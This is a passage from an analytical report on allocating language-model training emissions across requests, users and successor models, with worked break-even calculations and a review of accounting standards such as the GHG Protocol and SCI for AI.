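Suppose that BLOOM had answered a million requests a day. The first analyst counts only the GPUs' electricity in the final run, 24.7 tonnes, and assumes 25 months of use:

24.7 million g ÷ 760 million requests ≈ 0.03 g per request

The second counts the whole project, 123.8 tonnes, and assumes 13 months:

123.8 million g ÷ 395 million requests ≈ 0.31 g per request

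The two analysts' figures for an average request differ about tenfold. The gap is wider for a long request that takes 25 times as much computing. The first analyst still assigns it 0.03 grams, while the second, who assigns emissions by computing time, gets 7.8 grams, about 240 times as much.

The tenfold part of the gap applies to every request, while the rest appears only for unusually demanding ones. For a very light request, allocating emissions by computing time would bring the second figure down towards the first, so Bashir and colleagues' range describes an extreme comparison. However, a factor of two for lifetime is small, because it reflects only how many months a model is in use. Bashir and colleagues note that the number of requests varies by orders of magnitude between models.

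### Estimating lifetime requests from outside

In *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query*, Kron (2026) tried to estimate N for GPT-4. Kron divided ChatGPT's 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025 by an estimated 730 million weekly users to get about 3.4 queries per user per day. Kron then applied this rate to published user counts for the 25 months to May 2025, assuming that the number of users grew steadily between those counts.

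The paper gives the total as 0.9 trillion queries in one place and 1.4 trillion in another. Adding up the daily rates in its own table gives only about 0.54 trillion. With Kron's assumed training emissions of 10,000 tonnes, the charge comes to:

10 billion g ÷ 1.4 trillion ≈ 7 mg per query

10 billion g ÷ 0.54 trillion ≈ 19 mg per query

The paper gives a figure a thousand times too small, apparently because it labels kilograms as grams. Even the corrected figure is probably too low, since other models also answered ChatGPT's users during those months. If GPT-4 handled a third of the 0.54 trillion, its figure would be about 56 milligrams, not counting requests from other companies' software. An outsider therefore needs to know both a product's total traffic and how the provider divided it among models.

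*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a proposal for how companies should count the emissions of the AI they buy, calculates emissions per token instead of per request. It assumes that training emits 10,000 tonnes and that the model processes 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime, which comes to 0.1 kilograms per million tokens. The lifetime total is based on about 100 million daily users, 500 tokens per query and two years in service, so each user would have to send almost three queries a day to reach it.

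The proposal then considers an imaginary financial company that uses 17.6 billion tokens a year. Inference and hardware account for about 3.6 tonnes, and the training charge depends on the model's lifetime tokens:

| Lifetime tokens | Training charge for the company (tonnes per year) | Training's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 18 | 83% |
| 100 trillion | 1.8 | 32% |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.2 | 5% |

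The company's behaviour is the same in all three rows. If the provider retired the model after one year instead of two, with the same daily use, the charge would double to 3.5 tonnes, about half of the footprint. Retiring it after three months would raise the charge to 14 tonnes, about 80% of the footprint.

The 10,000 tonnes are uncertain too. They come from Meta's documentation for Llama 3.3, which the proposal cites as giving 11,390 tonnes and 7 million GPU-hours. At 700 watts per GPU, those hours would use 4,900 MWh and emit roughly 2,000 tonnes on an average American grid, so the 11,390 tonnes probably include other models. The figure is still plausible for a frontier model. For GPT-4, Kron calculates 4,200 to 6,000 tonnes and Morand and colleagues about 15,000, while the estimates for Grok 4 are several times higher.

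### Why the first figure is provisional

Providers can count the requests a model has answered so far, but even they can't know N, the lifetime total, when they publish the first figure. Bashir and colleagues point out that N depends on later events, such as a competitor's release, a change in prices or the success of software built on the model. They report that traffic to ChatGPT rose by 55% after the release of GPT-4o. If a model's lifetime requests turn out 55% higher than expected, its training footprint per request falls by about a third.

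One recommendation is to treat the figure for training emissions assigned to each request as provisional and correct it in three steps. At release, the provider makes a cautious forecast of total requests from the lifetimes of similar models and its planned capacity, and publishes its assumptions. Every quarter or year, it revises the forecast and applies the new figure to later requests. At retirement, it divides the training emissions by the actual number of requests and corrects the figures it has already published.

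Suppose that training emitted 18,000 tonnes and the provider expects the model to answer 60 billion requests over two years. The provider initially charges each request 0.30 grams. After six months the model has answered 15 billion requests, but a competitor has released a better one, and the provider halves its forecast of total requests to 30 billion. It now has to spread the 13,500 tonnes not yet charged over the remaining 15 billion requests, at 0.90 grams each. Only 10 billion of them arrive before the provider retires the model at the end of its first year.

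| Period | Requests (billion) | Charge per request (g) | Training emissions charged (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 15 | 0.30 | 4,500 |
| Months 7–12 | 10 | 0.90 | 9,000 |
| Left over at retirement | – | – | 4,500 |
| Final figure for all requests | 25 | 0.72 | 18,000 |

The final step distributes the remaining 4,500 tonnes by setting the charge for every request at 0.72 grams. Without any corrections, the provider would have charged 0.30 grams per request throughout, or 7,500 tonnes in total, and the other 10,500 tonnes would not have been counted in anyone's footprint.

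A practical drawback of the method is that early users learn a year later that their footprint was more than twice what they reported, while later users learn that they reported too much. Assigning the shortfall only to later requests also overstates an ageing model's footprint. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* suggests that providers publish an expiry date with their figures and update them within two quarters. It also lists the training share separately, so that customers can correct it without changing their inference figures.

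A cautious forecast of how many requests a model will answer has to account for declining use as well as early retirement. If a provider assumes that the traffic of the first days will continue for 12 months, but use halves every six weeks, it will expect six times as many requests as the model answers. Its first estimate of training emissions per request will then be a sixth of the final figure, even if it predicted the retirement date correctly.

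The final step is impossible for open-weight models because nobody can count all their requests. Bashir and colleagues suggest estimating the number of requests from downloads, samples of API traffic or surveys, and expect the result to be accurate only to an order of magnitude.

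## When does replacing a model save carbon?

Replacing a language model saves carbon only if the successor uses less energy for the same work and does enough work for the savings to exceed the emissions from its own training. If it saves 0.1 Wh per request, a successor with ChatGPT's 2025 traffic makes up for the emissions from a large training run in about six months. A successor with a twenty-fifth of that traffic takes 12 years.

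### Two kinds of life-cycle assessment

The amortised charge assigns each request a share of training emissions. This follows the approach of an attributional life-cycle assessment (LCA), which estimates what share of the world's emissions belongs to a product. The charge does not predict how emissions would change if a provider kept a model for another year. Predicting that takes a consequential LCA, which estimates how a decision changes emissions.

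*Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Ekvall, 2020) illustrates the difference between the two methods with a Swedish plant that supplies both heat and electricity. An attributional study of the heat divides the plant's emissions between the two products. A consequential study counts the plant's emissions and subtracts the emissions avoided because its electricity lets other power stations run less. An attributional study also uses the grid's average carbon intensity, whereas a consequential study ideally uses the marginal intensity, which is that of the power stations whose output changes because of the decision.

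Schaubroeck, Schaubroeck and colleagues (2021) argue in *Attributional & Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* that attributional and consequential studies can both cover the past, present or future. They reject the view some people hold that attributional studies look back and consequential ones look ahead. A forecast of a model's footprint per request is therefore still attributional if it only divides up the expected total. Ekvall considers the consequential method more accurate but sees other advantages in the attributional one. The consequential question is the relevant one when deciding whether to keep or replace a model.

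### The old model's training is sunk

No later decision can undo the emissions from training a model, so they are a sunk cost, which economists advise ignoring when deciding what to do next. *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy* (Bashir, Gohil and colleagues, 2024) calculates what happens when data-centre operators count past emissions in their decisions, though it studies servers rather than models. It tests a score from the Green Software Foundation that adds a share of a server's embodied emissions to the emissions from a job's electricity.

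One of their examples is a small data centre in Sweden with two servers. The figures are grams of CO2 for one unit of computing performance over a year:

| Server | Share of embodied emissions | Electricity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor from 2019 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Processor from 2023 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 1.01 |

An operator who follows the score runs the job on the older server. But the operator already owns both servers, so their combined embodied emissions of 0.56 grams are the same either way. Adding the emissions from running the job gives a total of 0.56 + 0.83 = 1.39 grams with the older server and 0.56 + 0.56 = 1.12 grams with the newer one. Following the score raises emissions by 24%.

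The researchers then applied the score to the 740 servers of an academic data centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Using it to assign jobs raised emissions by up to nearly 30%, depending on how busy the data centre was. If every server is in use, the order in which the operator fills them makes no difference. The percentages are rough because the calculation covers only the processors and assigns each job once instead of replaying a year of work, but the logic doesn't depend on them.

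By the same reasoning, high training electricity per request is not in itself a reason to keep using an old model. Suppose a developer used 45,000 MWh to train a model that has answered only 10 billion requests, which is 4.5 Wh per request. Answering another 10 billion would halve that figure, but at 0.3 Wh each it would also use 3,000 MWh more. If an already trained successor could answer them for 0.2 Wh each, it would use 2,000 MWh.

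Husom and colleagues quote Mistral AI's aim that training should be "amortized, and not wasted". This aim makes sense for a developer deciding whether to train a model, since a model that few people will use may not be worth its emissions. After training, more use lowers the average training emissions per use but doesn't remove any of the carbon already emitted.

Bashir, Gohil and colleagues don't conclude that embodied emissions are irrelevant. They want operators to count them when buying a server and ignore them when assigning jobs to it. For models, the corresponding distinction is between training a successor and switching to one:

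| Decision | Emissions it can still change |
|---|---|
| Whether to develop a successor | Experiments, the final training run and later requests |
| Whether to start the final run | The final training run and later requests |
| Whether to switch to a finished successor | Later requests only |

Switching to a successor can therefore save carbon even if the total savings never offset the emissions from training it. A customer who keeps an older, less efficient model to avoid the new one's training emissions saves no carbon, because those emissions have already occurred.

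Customers who quickly move to every new model also give developers more reason to train the next one. Ekvall describes a similar indirect effect in energy, where investing in a new technology can improve it and so lead to more investment. He notes that such effects can be very large. A thorough consequential study would try to include this effect, but it is hard to estimate how much one customer's choice affects a developer's plans.

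### The break-even calculation

Before training starts, a developer can calculate how many requests a successor would have to answer to make up for its training. T is the successor's training energy, and the saving is the difference between what the old and new models use per request:

break-even requests = T ÷ (energy per request of the old model − energy per request of the new one)

With 45,000 MWh for training and a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 Wh per request:

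45 billion Wh ÷ 0.1 Wh = 450 billion requests

The time this takes depends on the traffic:

| Saving per request (Wh) | Requests needed | Time at 2.5 billion a day | Time at 100 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 225 billion | 90 days | 6 years |
| 0.1 | 450 billion | 180 days | 12 years |
| 0.03 | 1.5 trillion | 600 days | 41 years |

Commercial models typically stay available for one to two and a half years. At 100 million requests a day, none of these three successors would break even in that time, including one that cut energy per request by two thirds. At 2.5 billion requests a day, all three could break even, although the last would need most of its life.

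Counting development energy makes the condition harder to meet. If experiments and other work bring the total to 5.6 times the energy of the final run, as in the Olmo 3 project, a saving of 0.1 Wh per request takes 2.5 trillion requests to offset it, or almost three years at the higher traffic. This total applies when deciding whether to start the project. Just before the final run, the energy for the experiments has also already been used, so the time needed is again 180 days.

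If use declines, a replacement model may never break even. If requests start at 2.5 billion a day and halve every six weeks, the successor answers only about 150 billion over its lifetime. To offset 45,000 MWh, it would have to save 0.3 Wh per request, which is all the energy the old model uses for each one.

The carbon break-even time also depends on the grids used for training and serving. Training on a grid at 57 grams per kWh and serving on one at 400 shortens it from 180 days to 26. Training on the 400-gram grid and serving on the 57-gram one lengthens it to about three and a half years, because each watt-hour saved on a clean grid avoids little carbon. These figures use average carbon intensities for simplicity, though marginal intensities would suit the question better.

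The calculation must also account for when the saving ends. If the developer would release another model after three months anyway, the first successor saves energy for only those three months. At 2.5 billion requests a day, this saving would offset half of the 45,000 MWh used to produce that successor.

### Cars and refrigerators

Researchers at the University of Michigan studied the same trade-off for household products. Their method, life-cycle optimisation, compares schedules for keeping and replacing a product over several decades and finds the one with the lowest total emissions. It counts the emissions from making each new unit and allows for improvements in later versions.

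*Life Cycle Optimization of Automobile Replacement* (Kim, Keoleian and colleagues, 2003) examined how long to keep mid-sized cars between 1985 and 2020. For a car driven 12,000 miles a year, a life of 18 years gave the lowest CO2 emissions and energy use. To minimize carbon monoxide and other air pollutants, cars of the 1980s and early 1990s were best replaced after three to six years, because newer cars emitted far less.

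Kim, Keoleian and Horie (2006), in *Optimal Household Refrigerator Replacement Policy for Life Cycle Energy, Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, found a different result for refrigerators: replacing them after 2 to 11 years, depending on the model year, minimised greenhouse gas emissions. New refrigerators were improving quickly, and their average energy use fell by about 60% between 1980 and 2002, according to the Center for Sustainable Systems' *Life Cycle Optimization of Household Refrigerator-Freezer Replacement*. Owners still replaced them after about 14 years. Keeping a refrigerator for 18 years was cheapest for the owner, but that was longer than the lifetimes that minimised emissions.

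Two recent studies show how much these results depend on what replaces the old product:

| Old product | Replacement | Life with the lowest greenhouse gas emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized car, 1985–2020 | Newer car of the same kind | 18 years |
| Refrigerator, 1985–2020 | Newer refrigerator | 2–11 years |
| Petrol car, 2026 study | Electric car | About 1 year in general |
| Household appliances in Germany, 2025 study | Most efficient new appliance | As long as possible in most cases |

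The third row comes from research by Elliott Campbell and Roland Geyer, described in UC Santa Cruz's *Thinking about trading your car in for an EV?* (2026). An electric car typically took about three years of driving to make up for the emissions from building it, and early replacement reduced emissions in 92% of the scenarios. The exceptions, which resemble the little-used models in the break-even table, were cars driven less than about 7,000 kilometres a year and some efficient hybrids in places with dirty grids.

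The German Environment Agency's *Using household appliances for longer pays off* (2025) reversed the older advice on refrigerators. It gives two main reasons why keeping appliances longer is better for the climate: they can't be made much more efficient, and cleaner electricity has made manufacturing a larger part of their footprint. Replacing a fridge-freezer now helps the climate only if the old one uses at least 340 kWh a year. A rule for replacing language models could become outdated in the same way, and probably much sooner.

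The car studies also show that replacement isn't always worthwhile when manufacturing is a small part of the total, contrary to a common argument. Spitzley, Kim and colleagues found in *Life Cycle Economics and Replacement Optimization for a Generic U.S. Family Sedan* that making a car took less than 10% of its life-cycle energy, yet replacing it every 18 years used the least energy. New cars of the same kind didn't save enough fuel to justify building them sooner. Similarly, even if training accounts for only 10% of a language model's footprint, a new model may not save enough carbon in use to justify training it.

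A simplified version of life-cycle optimisation works for models. Suppose that the energy per request of the best model a developer could train falls steadily. Frequent replacement uses more energy for training, while slow replacement leaves users on outdated models for longer. The total is lowest when these two losses are equal, which gives:

best interval in days = √(2 × T ÷ (requests per day × fall in energy per request each day))

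If a training run uses 45,000 MWh, the model handles 2.5 billion requests a day, and energy per request falls by 0.1 Wh each year, the best interval between models is about 12 months. If energy per request falls by only 0.01 Wh a year, the interval is just over three years. If traffic is also only 100 million requests a day, it is almost 16 years. The best interval grows with the square root of training energy, so a fourfold increase in training energy only doubles it. The formula assumes steady traffic and successors that do the same work, so it is better for comparing cases than for setting a release schedule.

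### Where the comparison with cars fails

The car-replacement model of Kim, Keoleian and colleagues accounts for the falling efficiency of old vehicles. A language model's weights don't deteriorate, and better chips and serving software reduce the energy per request of old models as well as new ones. A fair comparison therefore puts both models on the hardware that the provider would actually use. If a provider installs new chips and releases a new model in the same month, only part of the saving comes from the new model.

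Every driver who buys a new car eventually causes another car to be built, whereas one training run can serve any number of users. A household can therefore assess on its own whether replacing its car saves carbon. Whether training a new model saves carbon depends on how many people switch to it, which the developer has to estimate in advance.

The greatest difficulty in comparing a new language model with the one it replaces is that they do different work. A new refrigerator keeps the same food cold as the old one, so an analyst can compare their electricity use. But people use a new model for things they would not have asked of the old one, such as writing a whole program instead of a few lines. These requests are additional use, so the old model provides no baseline for them.

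### Do newer models use less energy for the same work?

A developer can't assume that a new model will use less energy per request than the one it replaces. Google reports a fall in energy per median prompt, which seems to favour fast replacement, but that figure covers a whole service. Sustainable AI Group compared individual models and found no such trend.

If the successor uses more energy per request than the model it replaces, the saving in the break-even formula is negative, and no number of requests can offset the training. For example, at 2.5 billion requests a day, a successor that uses 0.5 Wh per request instead of 0.3 Wh adds 500 MWh a day to the 45,000 MWh used for training. After a year, the total increase is about 227,500 MWh. A longer life makes this increase larger, although it lowers the successor's amortised training footprint.

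Reasoning models are the most likely replacements to use more energy per request. Jegham and colleagues, working from outside OpenAI, estimated that a short request to o3 used about 17 times as much energy as one to GPT-4o, though the estimate for o3 is very uncertain. Fernandez and colleagues note that the extra computing lets a reasoning model solve difficult tasks that would otherwise require additional training in a particular field. Some of the added energy may therefore replace energy that would have gone into that training.

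The better argument for a heavier successor is that it needs fewer attempts. If users repeat a request until the answer is right, and each attempt has the same chance of success, then:

energy per solved task = energy per attempt ÷ success rate

On hard tasks that the old model solves 30% of the time and the new one 80%, the heavier successor saves energy:

old model: 0.3 Wh ÷ 0.30 = 1.0 Wh

new model: 0.5 Wh ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.63 Wh

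The new model would make up for 45,000 MWh of training after 120 billion solved tasks. On easy tasks, where the old model succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 95%, the old model uses 0.33 Wh per solved task and the new one 0.53 Wh, so replacing it increases energy use. A model that uses more energy per attempt can reduce emissions only if its success rate is higher by a larger factor than its energy use. In practice, people don't always try again after a wrong answer. They also give up, correct it by hand or fail to notice the error, so the number of attempts saved is hard to observe.

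Providers could get both benefits by sending easy tasks to small models and hard ones to large models. *Emissions and Performance Trade-off Between Small and Large Language Models* (Garg, Gaba and colleagues, 2026) tested small models with at most 250 million weights, each fine-tuned for one task, and reports performance comparable to that of much larger models on four of six tasks. A model with 14 million weights was 95% accurate at judging whether a customer review was positive, compared with 94% for a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The best small model passed 13% of the tests for writing code, while DeepSeek R1 passed 66%.

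The study's evidence on emissions is much weaker. Garg and colleagues report that the small models emitted up to 13,000 times less per request, but they did not measure the large models' emissions. Instead, they scaled an old estimate of 4.32 grams per GPT-3 query by the number of active weights. This gives 1.4 grams for DeepSeek R1 to judge one review, about 15 times the location-based figure for Google's median prompt. The small models probably emit far less, but the size of the gap is unknown. The study also covers only inference, so it doesn't show how many requests a small model would need to handle to offset the emissions from its fine-tuning.

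### Rebound in total use

Even if a successor uses less energy on every task, its efficiency can encourage more use, which is called the rebound effect. If the extra use consumes more energy than the efficiency saves, which economists call the Jevons paradox, total emissions rise.

In the earlier example, a fairly small increase in requests caused by the replacement would cancel the energy saving. At 2.5 billion requests a day, the old model uses about 274,000 MWh a year. The successor, at 0.2 Wh per request, uses 182,500 MWh plus 45,000 MWh for training, so it saves about 46,000 MWh in its first year. If the replacement causes requests to grow by more than 25%, total energy use that year rises. Growth that would have happened with the old model doesn't count, because it would add requests in both cases.

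The most extensive evidence on rebound concerns training. Morand and colleagues suspect a producer rebound, in which developers use efficiency gains to build larger models. They found the link described earlier between efficient chips and higher energy use, and also found that computing per weight stayed level or rose despite better algorithms. But this evidence is a correlation. Developers had strong commercial reasons to build larger models anyway, and might have used even more energy to do so with less efficient chips. Measuring a rebound would require knowing how large the models would have been without the efficiency gains.

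Evidence from whole companies has the same weakness. Morand and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found a rebound effect at Facebook, and Google's figures showing that AI's share of the company's energy use stayed constant while its total energy use grew. Their own data do not cover inference, but they argue from other researchers' work that their findings should hold for it too.

Efficiency gains can offset most of the growth in demand for years, so a rebound need not cancel the whole saving. Morand and colleagues cite a study in which demand for computing in data centres grew exponentially between 2012 and 2018 while their energy use rose by only about 5%, mostly because work moved to large, efficient sites. They add that this no longer holds.

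Many statements about rebound in AI are arguments rather than measurements. Husom and colleagues say that efficiency has not reduced consumption because of the Jevons paradox, but they do not test this. Fernandez and colleagues mention that Microsoft's chief executive cited the paradox to reassure investors that demand for AI would "skyrocket". This was a forecast, and Microsoft would benefit if it came true.

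ChatGPT's traffic rose 55% after the release of GPT-4o, which is closer to the effect that matters here. If the new model caused all of that growth, the increase would be more than twice the level at which replacement stops saving carbon in the example. But new users may have come for better answers or new features rather than because of efficiency, in which case the growth would not strictly be a rebound. A consequential assessment would still have to include it, because it follows from the decision to release the model.

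Such an assessment would also have to account for what people do with the additional answers, since extra requests could replace more polluting activities or encourage them. López-Rauhut and colleagues distinguish the direct effects of developing and running AI from changes in the industries that use it and from broader changes in how people live. Including these changes makes the assessment more complete, but also much more dependent on assumptions about human behaviour.

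### Alternatives to training a successor

A developer who wants a better product does not always need a new model. Husom and colleagues organise the alternatives by the European Union's waste hierarchy, which ranks ways of dealing with waste from the most to the least desirable. They suggest these counterparts for language models:

| Step in the hierarchy | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
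| Prevention and reuse | Keep a model that is good enough, and supply new information through retrieval or reusable instructions |
| Recycling and recovery | Fine-tune the model, merge it with others, or compress it for smaller devices |
| Disposal | Delete copies that nobody uses |

Keeping a model for longer is the simplest of these, and it spares customers from adapting their software. But Husom and colleagues don't discuss the energy used to answer requests. Keeping a model saves carbon only if training its successor would emit more than the successor's greater efficiency would save. That may not be true for a very popular model.

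Retrieval lets a model look up documents before it answers, so it can use information that is newer than its training data. The retrieved text lengthens the prompt, so each request uses more energy. If the increase is 0.05 Wh per request, 900 billion requests use as much extra energy as a 45,000 MWh training run. A model that handles 2.5 billion requests a day reaches that total in about a year, while one that handles 100 million a day takes about 25 years. Retrieval is therefore most useful for keeping less popular models up to date, provided that outdated knowledge is their main problem.

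Low-rank adaptation, a common form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Merging combines the weights of several models, sometimes without further training. Both methods save carbon mainly when they let a developer postpone or skip a full training run. They do not necessarily reduce the energy used per request.

Fernandez and colleagues likewise suggest that continued training could delay the need to retrain a model from scratch. They propose using life-cycle assessment to compare continued training with full retraining and with retrieval, but they don't carry out the comparison.

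Turning Olmo 3's finished base model into the Instruct version took 0.4% as much electricity as training the base model, and turning it into the Think version took 6.5%. The gap narrows when experiments are included, because they made up a larger share of the later stages. If electricity use was proportional to computing, developing the Think version from the base model, including experiments, would have taken almost a quarter as much electricity as developing the base model. Reusing a base model would still save most of the energy. But these figures are only a rough guide, because they describe the first adaptation of a new model and don't show whether an old one could match a successor after the same treatment.

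Disposal probably matters least for carbon, although Husom and colleagues expect substantial savings from deleting unused models, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes. If storage draws one watt per terabyte, a 500-gigabyte copy would use about 4 kWh a year, and 10,000 copies would use 44 MWh, a thousandth of the training energy in the example. Deleting the last copy would also rule out every other option in the hierarchy.

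Husom and colleagues intend their framework to make people more aware of the resources that training consumes, and they don't expect it to become law or common practice in the short term. They think reuse and recycling are unlikely to spread much while capabilities improve so quickly, and they call it difficult and "perhaps unrealistic" to create effective incentives in an economy based on growth. They also accept that developers often need to train new models to test new methods or to correct biases and errors in existing ones.

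Adapting an old model avoids emissions if the company cancels a training run as a result. But competition may lead the company to train the successor on the same schedule anyway, in which case the adaptation adds to total emissions.

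## Who should be charged for training emissions, and what must be reported?

There is no accepted rule for which company should count the training emissions of a model that others build on. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in requiring energy data, but developers only have to document energy use for regulators, who must keep the information confidential.

### One base model, three firms

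Suppose that a developer emits 9,000 tonnes of CO2e in training an open-weight model. Three firms download it and fine-tune it for their own products, which takes 20 tonnes each, and thousands of customers use the products. The reported total depends on who counts the base model's training:

| Who reports the 9,000 tonnes | Training emissions in all four companies' accounts (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| The developer and all three firms | 36,060 |
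| Only the developer | 9,060 |
| Nobody | 60 |

Training Llama 3 produced 9,060 tonnes of emissions. Bashir and colleagues warn that if every company using the model reported its full training footprint, the same emissions would be counted thousands of times. The emissions can also go unreported if the developer publishes nothing and the companies using the model regard training as the developer's responsibility.

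ISO 14044 offers three procedures for a process that serves several products, and Bashir and colleagues find that none suits a base model. The preferred procedure is to expand the study to cover all the products together, so that the emissions need not be divided. This works for the heat and power plant in Ekvall's example, because its electricity replaces electricity from other power stations. But a customer-service chatbot and a legal research tool are not substitutes for each other, and it is unclear what each displaces. The expanded study would give one total for everything built on the model, and each firm would still not know its share.

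The other two procedures divide the emissions, either by a physical quantity, such as the number of requests, or by economic value. The results can be very different:

| Product | Share of requests | Charge by requests (tonnes) | Share of revenue | Charge by revenue (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | 80% | 7,200 | 20% | 1,800 |
| Coding assistant | 15% | 1,350 | 30% | 2,700 |
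| Legal research tool | 5% | 450 | 50% | 4,500 |

Dividing training emissions by revenue charges the legal tool ten times as much as dividing them by requests. For an open-weight model, an assessor can't calculate either charge, because nobody sees all the requests and companies don't disclose the revenue. If people running the model on their own computers made half of all requests, the three firms' charges by requests should be half of those in the table. Dividing by revenue would assign no emissions to people who use the model for free.

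Bashir and colleagues see the GHG Protocol's rules for joint ventures as a possible precedent for assigning training emissions, though nobody has tested the rules on open-weight models. Companies that own a plant together can each report emissions in proportion to their stake, or the company that controls the plant can report all of them. Firms that download a model own no stake in it, so only the control rule could work, and it would assign all the training emissions to the developer.

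### Three candidate rules

Bashir and colleagues list three simpler rules, none of which has become a convention. Under one, only the developer reports training, while the other firms report their own fine-tuning and inference. This counts every tonne once, but its drawback is that customers' own footprints stay the same even when models are replaced frequently.

Alternatively, the developer could publish an emission factor for each download or API call. If it expected a million downloads, each would be assigned 9 kilograms. A firm that served a billion requests from one copy would then report the same 9 kilograms as a student who downloaded the model and never used it. A factor per API call is much fairer, but it works only where the developer runs the model itself, and the developer would need to correct it when the model is retired.

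The remaining option is for each firm to declare a fraction of the emissions and explain its method. If the three firms declared 30%, 10% and 5%, more than half of the emissions would not be assigned to any firm. The declared fractions could also add up to more than 100%.

For open-weight models, it seems best for the developer to report the full amount and for customers to list any inherited share separately. Companies already report supply-chain emissions this way under the GHG Protocol. A developer reports emissions from purchased electricity under Scope 2, and a customer reports its share of them under Scope 3, which covers its supply chain, so the same tonnes appear in both companies' reports under different headings. It would be a mistake to let several customers each inherit the whole amount. Bashir and colleagues point to Catena-X, a data network for the car industry, as a way to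 pass such footprints from suppliers to buyers.

A published factor also needs a unit. In Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), a British climate consultancy recommends dividing training emissions by the energy used for inference instead of the number of requests, because this encourages users to choose lighter requests. Suppose that the base model uses 90 million kWh to answer 300 billion requests over its lifetime:

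by requests: 9 billion g ÷ 300 billion requests = 0.03 g per request

by energy: 9 billion g ÷ 90 million kWh = 100 g per kWh

An average request, which uses 0.3 Wh, is assigned 0.03 grams of training emissions under both methods. A long request that uses 30 Wh is assigned 0.03 grams under the first method and 3 grams under the second. Carbon Trust estimates that a five-second AI video made on the American grid emits 50 to 100 grams in total, and most of the difference between those figures depends on how large the training emissions are and how they are allocated.

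### Passing emissions on to the next model

A similar problem arises between models from the same developer. Experiments for one model help the developer build the next, which may also reuse the first model's training data. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. An assessor could therefore charge part of a model's training emissions to later models that build on it.

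Suppose that each new model takes 6,000 tonnes of experiments and data work and 3,000 tonnes for the final run, and that the developer passes half of the 6,000 tonnes on to the successor:

| Model | Own emissions (tonnes) | Received | Passed on | Charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Each one in between | 9,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Last | 9,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 12,000 |

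If part of each model's training emissions is charged to its successors, nearly every model in a long series receives as much from earlier models as it passes on to later ones. Charging successors therefore does little to reduce the carbon footprint of short lifetimes, unless reusing earlier work also lets the developer run fewer experiments.

How a large model's training emissions are divided matters more when the models differ greatly in use. Suppose that training a large model emitted 9,000 tonnes but few people use it, while training a small model distilled from it emitted another 100 tonnes and the small model answers 100 billion requests. The small model's own training adds 1 milligram to each request, or 91 milligrams if the large model's training is included. If the large model also has some users, neither assigning all of its training emissions to the small model nor assigning none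 is clearly right. The electricity the large model used to write the small model's training text is easier to assign, because the developer used it only to make the small model.

A rule that lets developers assign a model's training emissions to its successor needs a safeguard against assigning them to a successor that is never released. The rule could let a developer deduct emissions from one model only after adding the same number of tonnes to another model's account.

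### Tracking the derivatives of open models

*Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, January 2026) proposes Data and Impact Accounting, a public record of emissions from open models and their derivatives. Derivatives include fine-tuned versions, compressed copies and merged models. Each takes some computing to produce, and hardly anyone reports that computing.

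Under the proposal, publishers would add a short record to each model's page, listing the hardware, the training time, the grid's carbon intensity or the region, water use, and how they estimated the figures. Software such as CodeCarbon could fill in much of this. A lineage field would identify the base model and the main derivatives. For inference, the record would include energy per request under standard test conditions, and hosting companies could choose to report how much people use the model.

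A public dashboard, perhaps on Hugging Face, would add up the records for each family of models. Reporting would stay voluntary. Raza and colleagues expect large open-source laboratories and conferences to set the norm, training software to offer tracking by default, and model pages eventually to carry impact labels. The lineage field would show which models share a base model's emissions, so an analyst could avoid counting them twice, but it wouldn't determine who is responsible for them.

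The case for tracking derivatives rests partly on an estimate that doesn't follow from its inputs. Raza and colleagues cite 146 documented derivatives of Llama 3, each of which took between 1 and 500 GPU-hours, and conclude that together they took 0.5 to 3 times as much computing as the base models' 7.7 million GPU-hours. But even at the maximum for every derivative, the total is tiny:

146 × 500 = 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 1% of 7.7 million

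It would take 7,700 derivatives, at 500 GPU-hours each, to use half as much computing as the base models. There may be that many, since Hugging Face hosts over 2 million models, datasets and applications, but the documented derivatives don't confirm it. Raza and colleagues also suggest that visible records could cut redundant computing by 15–30%, because people could check whether someone had already made the version they need. If derivatives add only 1% to the base models' computing, the saving would equal at most 0.3% of the base models' computing. The records would at least show whether derivatives add closer to 1% or 50%.

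### Company totals and product standards

Under the GHG Protocol's corporate standard, a company reports its emissions in the year they occur and does not amortise them. If training a model emits 18,000 tonnes in December, the company reports the whole amount that year and none of it the next, even if that is when people use the model. For emissions per unit of service, Bashir and colleagues refer to two standards for product footprints, ISO 14067 and the GHG Protocol's product standard. Neither has specific rules for AI training.

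A company's yearly total is useful for judging short model lifetimes because it rises with every extra training run, and nobody has to predict how long the model will last. But it combines training with everything else the company does. A product footprint can show training separately, but the result depends on a forecast of how many requests the model will serve in its lifetime.

The Green Software Foundation's standard, SCI for AI, builds on a software standard that ISO adopted in 2024. According to Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026), the score is a rate:

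score = (energy × grid carbon intensity + embodied emissions) ÷ functional unit

The standard excludes carbon offsets. Its consumer score is per token for a language model and per completed workflow for an agent. Developers can calculate the provider score per arithmetic operation, per training token or per weight, none of which depends on how much people use the model. A developer that trains four similar models a year instead of one gets four similar scores, and no score rises if a model is retired after three months. To show the effect of short lifetimes, the developer would also have to publish total training emissions and the number of requests each model handled over its lifetime.

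The Green Software Foundation acknowledges that nobody has to verify the scores independently. Companies may also lack the data they need. In one case the foundation describes, a team knew how much data moved through its software but not how much power the hardware used, because another company owned the hardware. The foundation ratified SCI for AI in late 2025 and planned to submit it to ISO in the second quarter of 2026.

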